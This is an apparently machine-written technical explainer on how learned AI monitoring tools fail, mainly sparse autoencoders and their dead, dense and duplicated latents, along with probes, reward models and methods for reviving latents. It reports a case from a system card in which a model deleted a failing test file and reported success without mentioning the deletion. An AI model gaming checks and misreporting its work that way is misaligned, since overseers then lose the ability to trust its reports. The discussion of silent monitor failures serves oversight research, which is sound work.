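# Dead, dense and duplicated units: how learned monitoring tools fail

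## Monitoring tools that are trained, and how they can fail unseen

Learned monitoring tools are neural networks and classifiers that developers train to monitor another AI system, usually a larger one. That system is most often a large language model, which processes text in short pieces called tokens and predicts the next one. People can read what the model writes, but the text may leave out important information, and nobody can read all of it. Developers therefore train tools that analyze the model's internal numbers or grade its answers automatically. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lists the concepts active inside the model, a linear probe outputs a yes-or-no answer to one question about the model's internal state, and a reward model scores the model's answers.

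Training adjusts the parameters of these tools to lower the average error over many examples, and that average can be low even when parts of the tool do nothing useful. Some units never respond, some respond to almost everything, some duplicate one another, and some follow a cue that happened to predict the right answer in the training data. An operator may not notice these faults, because the tool reports nothing both when there is nothing to find and when it has missed something.

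### The sparse autoencoder

As a language model processes a token, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. This list is the token's activation at that layer, and it holds what the model has computed about the text so far. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The features then have to share numbers, and their directions overlap.

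An SAE tries to undo this sharing. It takes in one activation and rebuilds it from a few active units in a hidden layer that is much wider than the activation itself. Each hidden unit is a latent, with an encoder vector that detects a pattern and a decoder vector that writes the pattern back. (Shi and colleagues avoid the word "feature" for these units, since it is still an open question whether they match the model's own features.) With x for the activation, the SAE computes

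p = E(x − b) + c  (encoder)

z = S(p)  (sparsity step)

x̂ = Dz + b  (decoder)

The rows of E are the encoder vectors, the columns of D are the decoder vectors, and b and c are learned offsets. The entries of p are the pre-activations. The sparsity step S sets most of them to zero, and what remains in z is the list of active latents with their strengths. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

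where x − x̂ is the residual error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and λ sets how much sparsity is worth.

SAEs differ mainly in their activation function, S. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any pre-activation below it to zero. SAEs also differ in their sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues used ReLU and penalised the sum of the latents' values. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) used TopK without a sparsity penalty, because k already fixes how many latents are active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) paired JumpReLU with a penalty on the number of active latents. The average number of active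 latents per token is called L0.

A toy example shows the differences. Suppose the activation is x = (2, 1), both offsets are zero, and three latents have encoder and decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The pre-activations are then 2, 1 and −2.

- With ReLU, z = (2, 1, 0) and the SAE rebuilds x exactly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Yet the SAE can do better by being slightly wrong: latent values of 1.95 and 0.95 add 0.005 of squared error and save 0.01 of penalty, for a loss of 0.295. This is the shrinkage that led researchers away from penalising the sum.
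- With TopK and k = 1, z = (2, 0, 0). The SAE rebuilds (2, 0), the residual error is (0, 1) and the loss is 1.
- With JumpReLU and thresholds of 1.5, z is again (2, 0, 0), and the loss is 1 plus a penalty of 0.1 for one active latent.

If the activation is instead (2, 1.8), JumpReLU keeps both latents, since both exceed 1.5, while TopK still drops the weaker one. A TopK latent can thus have a large pre-activation and stay inactive because others were larger, which is awkward for anyone monitoring that particular latent. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) used an SAE trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4o, with TopK and k = 64. For detection, the researchers replaced TopK with JumpReLU so that they could compute each latent without the rest. They chose one shared threshold that left 64 latents active on an average token.

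To use an SAE for oversight, a reviewer reads the passages where a latent fires most strongly, gives the latent a label such as "deception", and then looks for new text where it fires.

### Linear probes and reward models

A linear probe skips the dictionary of concepts and goes straight for one property. It needs labelled examples, say harmful and harmless prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, collect the activation of every token in a prompt at a layer near the middle of the model. The basic probe multiplies each activation by one learned weight vector w, averages over the n tokens, and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

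score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·x + b ),  with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Training minimises cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for a harmful example and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one. For a single token with x = (2, 1), w = (1, −1) and b = 0, the score is σ(1), about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the example was harmful and 1.31 if it was harmless. After training, the operator picks a threshold and intervenes when the score passes it.

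Averaging can hide a strong signal on a rare token. If one token in a thousand gives w·x = 10 and all the others give −1, the mean is about −0.99 and the score only 0.27. Kramár and colleagues found that existing probes generalise poorly from short to long inputs, and some of their own designs take the highest-scoring token or window instead of the mean. Even a successful probe can predict something that the model never uses, since Shi and colleagues point out that many properties are linearly readable in randomly initialised networks too.

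A reward model takes in a prompt and a candidate answer, and puts out a single number r. It is usually a language model itself, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a score. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a human judge (or another model) preferred. The standard loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the preferred answer 2 points higher than the other, and 0.69 when the two scores are equal. The loss depends only on the difference, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Developers mainly use reward models to train language models towards higher-scoring answers, but they can also use the scores to rank or filter answers after training, or to choose conversations for a person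 to read.

### The tools in current use

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model has already computed, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it, whereas checking every request with a comparably capable language model could double that cost. Their selected probe made fewer errors than language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, though with wide error bars. The team warns that probes remain fragile when inputs differ from the training data.

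Some monitors score the user's input. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes that score every token while the model is still writing, so a system can step in partway through an answer. The paper treats wide adoption as still to come, partly because per-token monitoring is practical only when engineers build the probe into the software that runs the model.

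Anthropic used an SAE in pre-release testing of Claude Mythos Preview, according to the model's system card (April 2026). The SAE was trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. An automated pipeline picked out latents for concepts that included deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a task by illegitimate means) and awareness of being tested. The team then sampled transcripts from training, took each latent's highest value on each transcript, and flagged those in the 99th percentile of a reference set. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. After removing clusters where, for instance, the model was only reading about the concept, people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one flagged episode, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched a file system for the criteria by which its task would be scored.

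The choice of tool is changing quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 relies on a natural language autoencoder to review model internals. This tool converts an activation into a description in words. It is also a trained network, and its descriptions also need checking.

### Dead, dense and duplicated latents on one histogram

The usual health check for an SAE is a histogram of how often its latents activate. A latent's frequency is the share of tokens on which it is above zero. The histogram shows how many latents fall at each frequency, on a logarithmic scale because the frequencies span many orders of magnitude. The frequencies of all latents add up to L0, the average number of latents active per token. An SAE with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 50 therefore has an average frequency of 0.15%, whatever the shape of the histogram.

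Healthy latents fire more often than dead ones and less often than dense ones. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that, at an L0 of 32, the median latent fired on 0.24% to 1.10% of tokens, depending on the SAE's training method. A healthy latent for a rare concept can fire much less often. Bricken and colleagues show a histogram of firing rates with two peaks, near one token in 100,000 and one in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the higher-rate group had a recognisable meaning, but almost none in the lower-rate group did.

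Dead latents, which have not fired at all over a stated number of tokens or training steps, are at the far left. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the model Llama-3.1-8B, counts latents that stay silent over 100,000 tokens and accepts about 10% of them. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens, and Bricken and colleagues used 12,500 training steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations. A latent that fires on one token in a million, with independent firings, has a 90% chance of looking inactive over 100,000 tokens and almost no chance of looking dead over 10 million. A percentage of dead latents therefore means little without its window. Bricken and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, in which latents in the rarest hump are dead for practical purposes but escape the count.

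Dense latents are at the far right. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) puts the line at 10% of tokens. It argues that many dense latents track something real in the model, so density alone does not prove a defect. *Llama Scope* aims to keep such latents below 2% of the total. Its SAEs with 32,768 latents and 50 active per token always meet this limit, because fewer than 500 latents, or about 1.5%, could each fire on more than a tenth of tokens. A small percentage can also understate how active dense latents are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that latents above the 10% line made up less than 0.06% of an SAE with about 131,000 latents. That is at most 79 latents, but 79 would fill about eight of the active places on an average token.

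The histogram does not reveal duplicated latents, which detect and write nearly the same direction. Two copies with the same offset and threshold fire on the same tokens and fall in the same bar, but so do hundreds of latents that share only their firing frequency. Finding duplicates requires comparing the latents' vectors. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, did this for an SAE in which more than half of the latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, although their decoder vectors differed, and on one input 95% of them fired together. From the histogram alone, they would have looked like many separate, very rare concepts.

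### Counterparts in the other tools

A linear probe has one output, so it has no hidden units that could die or duplicate one another, but its weight vector can still point in the wrong direction. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained probes to detect harmful intent, using harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another. The datasets differed in formatting, for example in whether prompts ended in brackets. A probe could have used the formatting to separate them and scored well on held-out prompts from the same two sources. The team noticed the problem with the help of SAE latents and made the formatting uniform before running the comparison. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment, is called a shortcut.

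The corresponding fault in reward models is reward-model collapse, in which the scores lose the information needed to tell good answers of the relevant kind from bad ones. The scores may bunch together, or they may still vary with something else, such as length or tone.

### Silent failure

A silent failure occurs when a monitor misses what it should catch while its usual quality metrics stay good. These metrics are reconstruction error and L0 for an SAE, accuracy on held-out examples for a probe, and the share of held-out pairs ranked correctly for a reward model. All of them are averages, and the events that matter for safety tend to be rare. If a concept occurs on one token in a million and the SAE has no working latent for it, the error on those tokens could double while the average error rises by only about one part in a million. Similarly, a reward model might rank 92% of ordinary pairs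 correctly but guess at random on the one pair in twenty where the correct ranking depends on whether an answer gives dangerous advice. Its overall accuracy would still be 89.9%, which is unlikely to raise concern.

The standard metrics for SAEs are unreliable even without rare events. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether their SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure, which compares the SAE's reconstruction with setting the activation to zero. But when GPT-4 ran on the reconstructed activations, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. Shi and colleagues cite a result in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Smith and colleagues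 note that the few latents that fire all the time and mean little barely affect the average interpretability of randomly chosen latents.

All these faults are in the tool, but they are easy to confuse with faults in the monitored model. A model that deceives its users needs different training, whereas an SAE without a latent for deception needs repair or replacement, and fixing it doesn't change how the model behaves. Reward models are the exception, because developers train language models on their scores, so an error in the scores can become part of the language model's behavior. Anthropic avoided this with its SAE by never using the latents' values as a training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the latents had revealed.

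The Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which an SAE may have missed something that another tool detected. Asked to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files, the model broke another test, deleted the file that contained it, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Its written reasoning never referred to grading. Anthropic then applied an activation verbalizer, a separate network trained to describe activations in words, and the descriptions referred to a grader on roughly a tenth of the tokens. The SAE showed a latent for knowingly breaking rules but none for awareness of a grader. Anthropic attributed the gap to the SAE, which may have been too small to learn such a latent. That inference is reasonable but not secure, since Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer can invent details, and it did not test whether this hidden awareness affected what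 the model did. Still, reviewers using only the SAE would have had no sign that grading figured in the model's activations.

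## What a dead latent is and how training produces it

A larger SAE has more latents, but the extra latents help a monitor only if they fire. In large SAEs, many latents stop firing during training and never start again. Once a latent no longer fires on any token, its weights receive no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it.

### Why a silent latent stops learning

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Take one latent in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, which is the penalty on the sum of the latents' values. Let e be its encoder vector, d its decoder vector (fixed at length 1), c its offset, p its pre-activation and z its value. On a single token, the gradients are

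for e: g × s × (x − b)

for c: g × s

for d: −2z × (x − x̂)

with g = λ − 2 d·(x − x̂)

Here s is the slope of the sparsity step, or how fast z changes with p. In the factor g, the penalty λ always pushes z down, while the second term pushes z up if the residual error still contains some of the latent's direction.

ReLU has slope 1 when p is positive and slope 0 when p is negative. A latent with negative p therefore has s = 0 and z = 0, so all three gradients are zero, even if the residual error is large and the latent could have removed much of it. Training averages gradients over a batch of thousands of tokens, so a latent gets some correction if it fires on at least one of them and none if it never fires.

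With TopK, the slope is 1 for the k latents with the largest pre-activations and 0 for the rest. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a TopK latent can die with a positive pre-activation because k others are larger on every token. JumpReLU has slope 0 below the latent's threshold. This would leave the threshold without a useful gradient, so developers substitute an artificial slope near it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), this slope covers pre-activations up to 1 above or below the threshold. The artificial slope can still move a latent just under its threshold, but not one far below.

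A dead latent can come back if other parts of the SAE change. Its pre-activation depends on b, which all latents share, and under TopK its rank depends on the other latents' pre-activations. Simon and colleagues observed both kinds of revival. In the earlier toy example with k = 1 and pre-activations of 2, 1 and −2, the second latent would start to fire and learn as soon as the first latent's pre-activation dropped below 1.

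### One update by hand

A latent can be useful and still die. Suppose that λ is 0.1, all offsets are zero, and the first entry of every activation is 2, which another latent rebuilds exactly. The second entry carries a faint concept, with strength 0.04 on the current token. The latent for this concept has encoder and decoder vectors (0, 1), so p and z are both 0.04 and the residual error is zero. Only the penalty is left in g, which equals 0.1. The gradients are

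for e: 0.1 × (2, 0.04) = (0.2, 0.004)

for c: 0.1

for d: 0

Training moves each weight against its gradient, by an amount that the learning rate sets. A rate of 0.25 is far higher than developers use, but it lets one step do the work of many:

e = (0, 1) − 0.25 × (0.2, 0.004) = (−0.05, 0.999)

c = 0 − 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.025

p = (−0.05 × 2) + (0.999 × 0.04) − 0.025 = −0.085

The latent no longer fires on this token, and the loss is lower because dropping the concept adds 0.0016 of squared error but removes 0.004 of penalty. More generally, the loss is lowest when components weaker than λ/2 (here 0.05) are left out.

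The update does harm on other tokens where the same concept is present. Suppose the concept has a strength of 0.12 on some of them. Before the update, firing on those tokens added 0.012 to the penalty but removed 0.0144 of squared error, so the latent lowered the loss. After the update, its pre-activation there is −0.1 + 0.12 − 0.025, or about −0.005. If the concept is never stronger than 0.12, the latent no longer fires anywhere, and no gradient will undo the update.

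### What counts as dead

A short counting window can make a working latent look dead. If a latent fires on a fraction f of tokens, independently from token to token, the chance that it never fires in N tokens is (1 − f)^N, or roughly e^(−fN). The table applies this formula to two latents that work correctly but detect rare concepts.

| Counting window | Chance of looking dead if the concept occurs once per million tokens | Chance if it occurs once per 20 million tokens |
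|---|---|---|
| One batch of 4,096 tokens | 99.6% | 99.98% |
| 2 million tokens | 14% | 90% |
| 10 million tokens | under 0.01% | 61% |
| 12,500 steps of 8,192 tokens (102 million) | practically zero | 0.6% |

Assuming that firings are independent understates the chance that a latent stays silent throughout a window. A latent for an obscure disease might fire 20 times in one article and then not again for a long time. If it fires on one token in a million overall, a window of 10 million consecutive tokens contains an average of 0.5 articles that trigger it. The chance that it never fires in that window is then about 61%, compared with almost zero if firings were independent. Shuffling activations from different documents, as Bricken and colleagues do before training, reduces this problem.

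Windows measured in steps are hard to compare across projects because batch sizes differ. Gao and colleagues mostly use batches of 131,072 tokens. At that size, 12,500 steps would cover 1.6 billion tokens, while their own window of 10 million tokens takes about 76 steps.

More recent papers still count dead latents in different ways. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a window of 10,000 steps, or between 10 and 50 million tokens, so that rare latents have time to fire. It also logs the share of latents that stay silent within a single batch, but calls this figure noisy because latents for rare, meaningful concepts often look dead. It also measures the recovery rate, the share of latents dead in one window that fire in the next, which rare latents can inflate too. With windows of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires once per 14 million tokens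 has about an even chance of looking dead in the first window and, if it does, about the same chance of "recovering" in the second, without any change to its weights.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a higher threshold and treats a latent as dead if it fired fewer than five times in the window. A working latent that should fire five times on average would be classed as dead 44% of the time. The training procedure then resets the latents it has classed as dead, so a short window or a high threshold can erase a working latent for a rare concept, which may be the kind that a safety monitor needs.

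*SynthSAEBench* (2026) trains SAEs on artificial data and checks for dead latents over a million samples. Many of the latents it flags as dead do fire occasionally, but much less often than once per million samples. The paper interprets them as a sign that training has settled on a poor solution, rather than as detectors of rare concepts. Distinguishing the two requires looking at what the latent responds to or at its weights, because both can have the same firing count.

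### The ultralow-frequency cluster

The best-studied nearly dead latents are those in the rarer of the two peaks in Bricken and colleagues' histogram, which fire on about one token in 10 million. The team named this peak the ultralow density cluster. In the SAE they studied most closely, 168 of 4,096 latents (4%) never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 (7%) fired on fewer than one in a million. The team left both groups out of its analysis. In SAEs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty, the cluster overlapped with the useful latents on the histogram, so the team needed each latent's offset and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors to tell them apart.

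Bricken and colleagues suspected that the cluster came from SAE training rather than the language model, but could not explain how. In Nanda's replication, nearly all the rare latents shared one encoder direction, and according to its summary, the same direction appeared again when he trained with a different random seed. He took this as a sign that the direction reflected something true about the language model. He then trained an SAE whose weights had to be orthogonal to that direction, and a new cluster formed along a different one. He could not work out what the original direction meant.

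In the February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Templeton, Batson and Henighan proposed an explanation based on which of the language model's neurons the rare latents read from. Almost all of the rare latents' encoder weight was on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Useful latents had similar weights on those neurons but also had large weights on others.

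The proposed mechanism starts with latents that never acquire a decoder direction that reduces the error. Whenever such a latent fires, the gradient pushes its value down, and over time its weights on informative neurons shrink towards zero. Weakly active neurons, however, reach the encoder as nearly constant, nonzero inputs because the SAE subtracts the shared offset b before encoding. A weight of the opposite sign on a constant input lowers the pre-activation on every token, just as a more negative offset c would. Gradient descent silences the latent by adjusting both these weights and c. Since the constant inputs are the same for all latents, the failing ones end up with the same encoder direction.

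The update calculated above is a small example of this. The new weight of −0.05 on the constant first entry subtracts 0.1 from the pre-activation on every token, four times as much as the change in c. Any other latent that the penalty pushed down would get a negative weight on the same entry.

This account fits most of the odd facts. The decoder vectors look random because they never learned anything, and the encoder direction stays the same when the seed changes because the weakly active neurons belong to the language model. The account also fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that longer training kills more of the latents in the cluster. A latent that fires on one token in 10 million gets only about 800 corrections in a training run of 8 billion tokens. Each correction that pushes it toward silence makes it fire less often, which makes the next correction rarer, so it approaches silence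 slowly.

Anthropic confirmed some implications on larger models, but it presents the cause as a hypothesis and asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results at a lab meeting. The note also does not address the orthogonality experiment. Perhaps the SAE built a negative offset from some other nearly constant combination of neurons, but that would need a test. If the account is right, the cluster consists of latents that the L1 penalty pushed towards inactivity before they became useful, and it has no special meaning.

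### How the dead share grew with dictionary size

Dead latents became a bigger problem as developers built larger SAEs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained three ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Latents in the SAE | Dead share | Live latents (approximate) |
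|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest SAE had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so most of the added capacity was wasted. It was still the most detailed of the three, so a high share of dead latents doesn't necessarily mean fewer working ones.

Some of the 65% may have been counted as dead only because their concepts were too rare to appear in the test sample. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE had a 50% chance of containing a latent for a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest SAE, that is slightly rarer than one in 12 million. A latent that fired once for each mention of such a concept would have more than a 40% chance of never firing in the test sample. Templeton and colleagues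 expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, but they did not estimate how many of the 22 million were of this kind.

TopK SAEs had the same problem. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Their published comparison used an SAE with 2 million latents and k = 32 on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. At that rate, about 200,000 latents would have remained. With an extra loss for dead latents and a better starting point for the encoder, only 7% died in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4.

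Size can matter because, with k fixed, more latents compete for the same number of active places per token. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed to finish training on GPT-2 small grew only as about n^0.6, where n is the number of latents. An SAE 32 times larger would then train on 8 times as many tokens, so its average latent would fire, and therefore learn, a quarter as many times during training. The team notes that this trend cannot continue forever, since each latent's share of the training signal would approach zero. The concepts left for the extra latents are also rarer, so those latents have fewer chances to learn something useful before the penalty or the competition stops them from firing.

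The share of dead latents depends on more than the SAE's size, though. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a revised training recipe that left fewer than 1% of latents dead over 10 million samples, and reports no trouble with SAEs of up to several million latents. A month later, Templeton and colleagues used this recipe on Claude 3 Sonnet, and 35% of the latents in their 4-million-latent SAE were dead. A low share of dead latents in one set of experiments is therefore weak evidence that the share will be low for another model.

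### Training settings that raise the dead share

Bricken and colleagues list several settings that seemed to produce more dead latents: a learning rate that is too high, batches that are too small, too many training steps, and redundant data, meaning many tokens from the same context or repeated passes over one dataset. The choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. Their advice is based more on experience and anecdote than on controlled comparisons, but the toy example shows the effect of the learning rate. With a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.25, the first update leaves the latent with a pre-activation of 0.095 on the stronger tokens, so it keeps firing there, and the reconstruction term would stop its decline at 0.07. The larger step jumps past 0.07 to a point where the gradient is zero. Gao and colleagues also noticed, without testing it systematically,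 that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate late in training.

A strong sparsity penalty has a similar effect because it raises the λ/2 threshold that a concept must exceed. Simon and colleagues report that large penalties or learning rates can kill latents even when none are dead at the start. Raising the penalty gradually gives latents time to learn a useful direction before it reaches full strength. Anthropic's 2024 recipe raises λ from zero over the first 5% of training, and its 2025 recipe raises it over the whole run. The 2025 recipe also sets the initial offsets so that around 10,000 latents fire on each token at first, which Anthropic considers important for avoiding dead latents.

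For TopK SAEs, the corresponding setting is k. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on embeddings for medical search, where each embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text. With 9,216 latents on Gemini embeddings, 29.4% of latents were dead at k = 64, 14.1% at k = 128 and 4.1% at k = 256. With 3,072 latents on embeddings from another model, BGE, the share fell from 5.5% to 1.0% over the same range. *SynthSAEBench* also found more dead latents when few could be active at once, even with an extra loss designed to revive them. So a developer who lowers k to get shorter, more readable lists of concepts may lose some of the latents that would have appeared on them.

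Longer training can increase or decrease the number of dead latents. Without countermeasures, it may kill latents that were already failing, as Bricken and colleagues saw. If training includes a revival loss, dead latents have more time to recover. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) used such a loss and found that sparser SAEs took much longer to recover their dead latents, especially when they had many latents. Some of these SAEs never reached 90% alive latents.

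With good settings, Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. But when they used the same architecture, dictionary size, sparsity and range of learning rates across language, vision, protein and genomic models, the share of dead latents varied from under 5% to over 95%. They attribute this variation mainly to the shape of the activations.

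## Reviving dead latents: resampling, ghost gradients and auxiliary losses

A latent that never fires gets no gradient, so a developer can revive it only by overwriting its weights, as resampling does, or by adding another source of gradient, as ghost gradients and AuxK do. Later training recipes try to prevent latents from dying. All of these methods can sharply reduce the number of dead latents, at least on some models, but it is harder to establish whether the revived latents detect anything worth monitoring.

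### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues reset dead latents four times during training, after 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 steps. Each reset had six parts:

1. List the latents that have not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on each of 819,200 randomly chosen activations.
3. Give each activation a chance of selection proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw one activation, scale it to length 1 and make it the latent's decoder vector.
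5. Point the encoder vector the same way, with 0.2 times the average length of the live latents' encoder vectors, and set the latent's offset to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser for every changed weight. The optimiser, Adam, keeps running averages of past gradients, and the old averages describe the old latent.

Squaring the loss in part 3 strongly favours the activations that the SAE rebuilds worst. Here are the weights for a sample of four activations:

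| Activation | Loss | Squared loss | Chance of selection | Chance if proportional to the loss itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 10% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2.4% | 10% |
| C | 2 | 4 | 9.5% | 20% |
| D | 6 | 36 | 85.7% | 60% |

With ten dead latents, eight or nine would probably start at D. They would have identical weights and get identical gradients, so in a ReLU SAE they would stay copies of one another. Such collisions are much less likely among 819,200 activations, but high-loss activations are still oversampled. If one activation in 1,000 has ten times the loss of the others, these high-loss activations get about 9% of the draws.

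Resampling can still miss very rare concepts. Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million, the loss on that token is ten times the loss elsewhere, and 1,000 latents are dead. The sample has a 56% chance of containing the concept, and a given reset has only about a 9% chance of pointing any latent at it.

The short encoder vector in part 5 limits the disturbance to the rest of the SAE. Suppose the SAE reconstructs x = (2, 1) as (2, 0), for a squared error of 1, and live encoder vectors have length 1. Resetting a latent to this activation gives it the decoder vector (0.89, 0.45) and the encoder vector (0.18, 0.09). Its pre-activation is 0.45, so it adds (0.4, 0.2) to the reconstruction, and the squared error falls to 0.8. With a full-length encoder vector, it would add (2, 1) to the existing (2, 0), and the error would rise to 4.

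The same example suggests why resampling is still disruptive. The new decoder vector copies the whole activation, including the part other latents already reconstruct, and the new latent also fires on activations the SAE already reconstructs well. If the SAE already reconstructed (3, 0) exactly, the new latent would add (0.48, 0.24) to the reconstruction and create a squared error of 0.29. Such errors add up when many latents change at once. Bricken and colleagues saw the loss jump after resampling, and training diverged when they resampled too often.

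They nevertheless found that resampling lowered the total loss and increased the number of latents in the higher-frequency group, which were mostly interpretable. It also worked better than giving dead latents new random weights. But the last reset came a tenth of the way through the million training steps, so nothing revived latents that died later.

### Ghost gradients

In January 2024, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton of Anthropic proposed a replacement that acts at every training step. Their method, ghost gradients, adds a term to the loss in five parts:

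1. Run the SAE as usual, and compute the residual error and the reconstruction loss.
2. Run it again using only the dead latents, here those that have not fired for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the output of this second pass to half the length of the residual error.
4. Compute the squared difference between the residual error and the scaled output.
5. Scale this difference to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total loss.

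Training treats the quantities used in both rescalings as constants, so no gradient flows through them. The exponential supplies the missing gradient because e^p and its slope are always positive, whereas ReLU has slope 0 for a negative pre-activation p. Halving the length in part 3 keeps the ghost output smaller than the error it should match, which tends to push pre-activations up.

The latent that died in the earlier hand calculation shows the effect. Its pre-activation was about −0.005 on tokens where its concept had strength 0.12, so the residual error there was (0, 0.12). In the second pass its value is e^(−0.005), or 0.995, and part 3 shrinks its output to (0, 0.06). The squared difference is 0.0036, which part 5 multiplies by 4 to match the reconstruction loss of 0.0144. The gradient for p is then

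−2 × 0.06 × 0.06 × 4 = −0.029

Training moves against the gradient, so the pre-activation p rises and the latent starts to fire again. If the latent's decoder vector were (1, 0) instead, the gradient would be about +0.006, which would push p down while another gradient turned the decoder vector towards the residual error. Ghost gradients therefore both revive dead latents and steer them towards what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

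Anthropic reported that ghost gradients left very few dead latents, and often none. The resulting SAEs matched or outperformed resampled ones with the same number of live latents. Ghost gradients roughly doubled the compute needed for training, but Jermyn and Templeton argued that they could still save compute overall, since more than half the latents in very large SAEs could die even with resampling. If half of an SAE's latents are dead, an SAE half its size with none dead has just as many live latents, and doubling the smaller one's training compute only brings it level with the larger one's.

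The case for ghost gradients weakened within two months. In February, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the ghost loss applied to all of them. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones, and the team said it did not have a good understanding of when or why they worked. In March, Anthropic reported that several earlier interventions no longer helped meaningfully after bug fixes and other changes to training. Notes on the January and February posts point to that update for the team's changed view of ghost gradients. By April, Anthropic's training recipe used neither ghost gradients nor resampling.

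Google DeepMind replicated ghost gradients and found that they did worse than resampling. One weakness is that part 3 fixes the total length of the ghost output however many latents contribute to it, so a lone dead latent gets a far stronger push than each of ten thousand would. Multiplying the ghost loss by the share of latents that are dead corrects for this and made ghost gradients competitive with resampling. The correction also removed the benefit of treating all latents as dead at the start. Anthropic's bug may therefore have helped by spreading the ghost loss over more latents, which weakened the push on each.

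The exponential also sometimes made training diverge, because it became huge when a latent that the training code had wrongly marked as dead fired strongly. Capping the function at 1 fixed this. Even with the improvements, Google DeepMind saw no compelling reason to give up resampling as its default.

### AuxK

AuxK, the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, also trains dead latents on the residual error, but without the exponential or the rescaling to half length. Let r = x − x̂ be the residual error on a token. AuxK picks the dead latents with the largest pre-activations and uses them to rebuild r:

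r̂ = D z_aux

L_aux = ‖r − r̂‖²

total loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux

Here z_aux contains the values of the chosen dead latents and zeros for all others. Gao and colleagues typically choose 512 dead latents per token and set α to 1/32. The number 512 is a power of two close to half the width of GPT-2 small's activations, and training is not very sensitive to either setting. AuxK adds about 10% to training compute because it reuses the pre-activations from the main pass, which take the most compute. At large scale the extra loss was very occasionally an invalid number, so the code sets it to zero in those cases to keep the run from collapsing.

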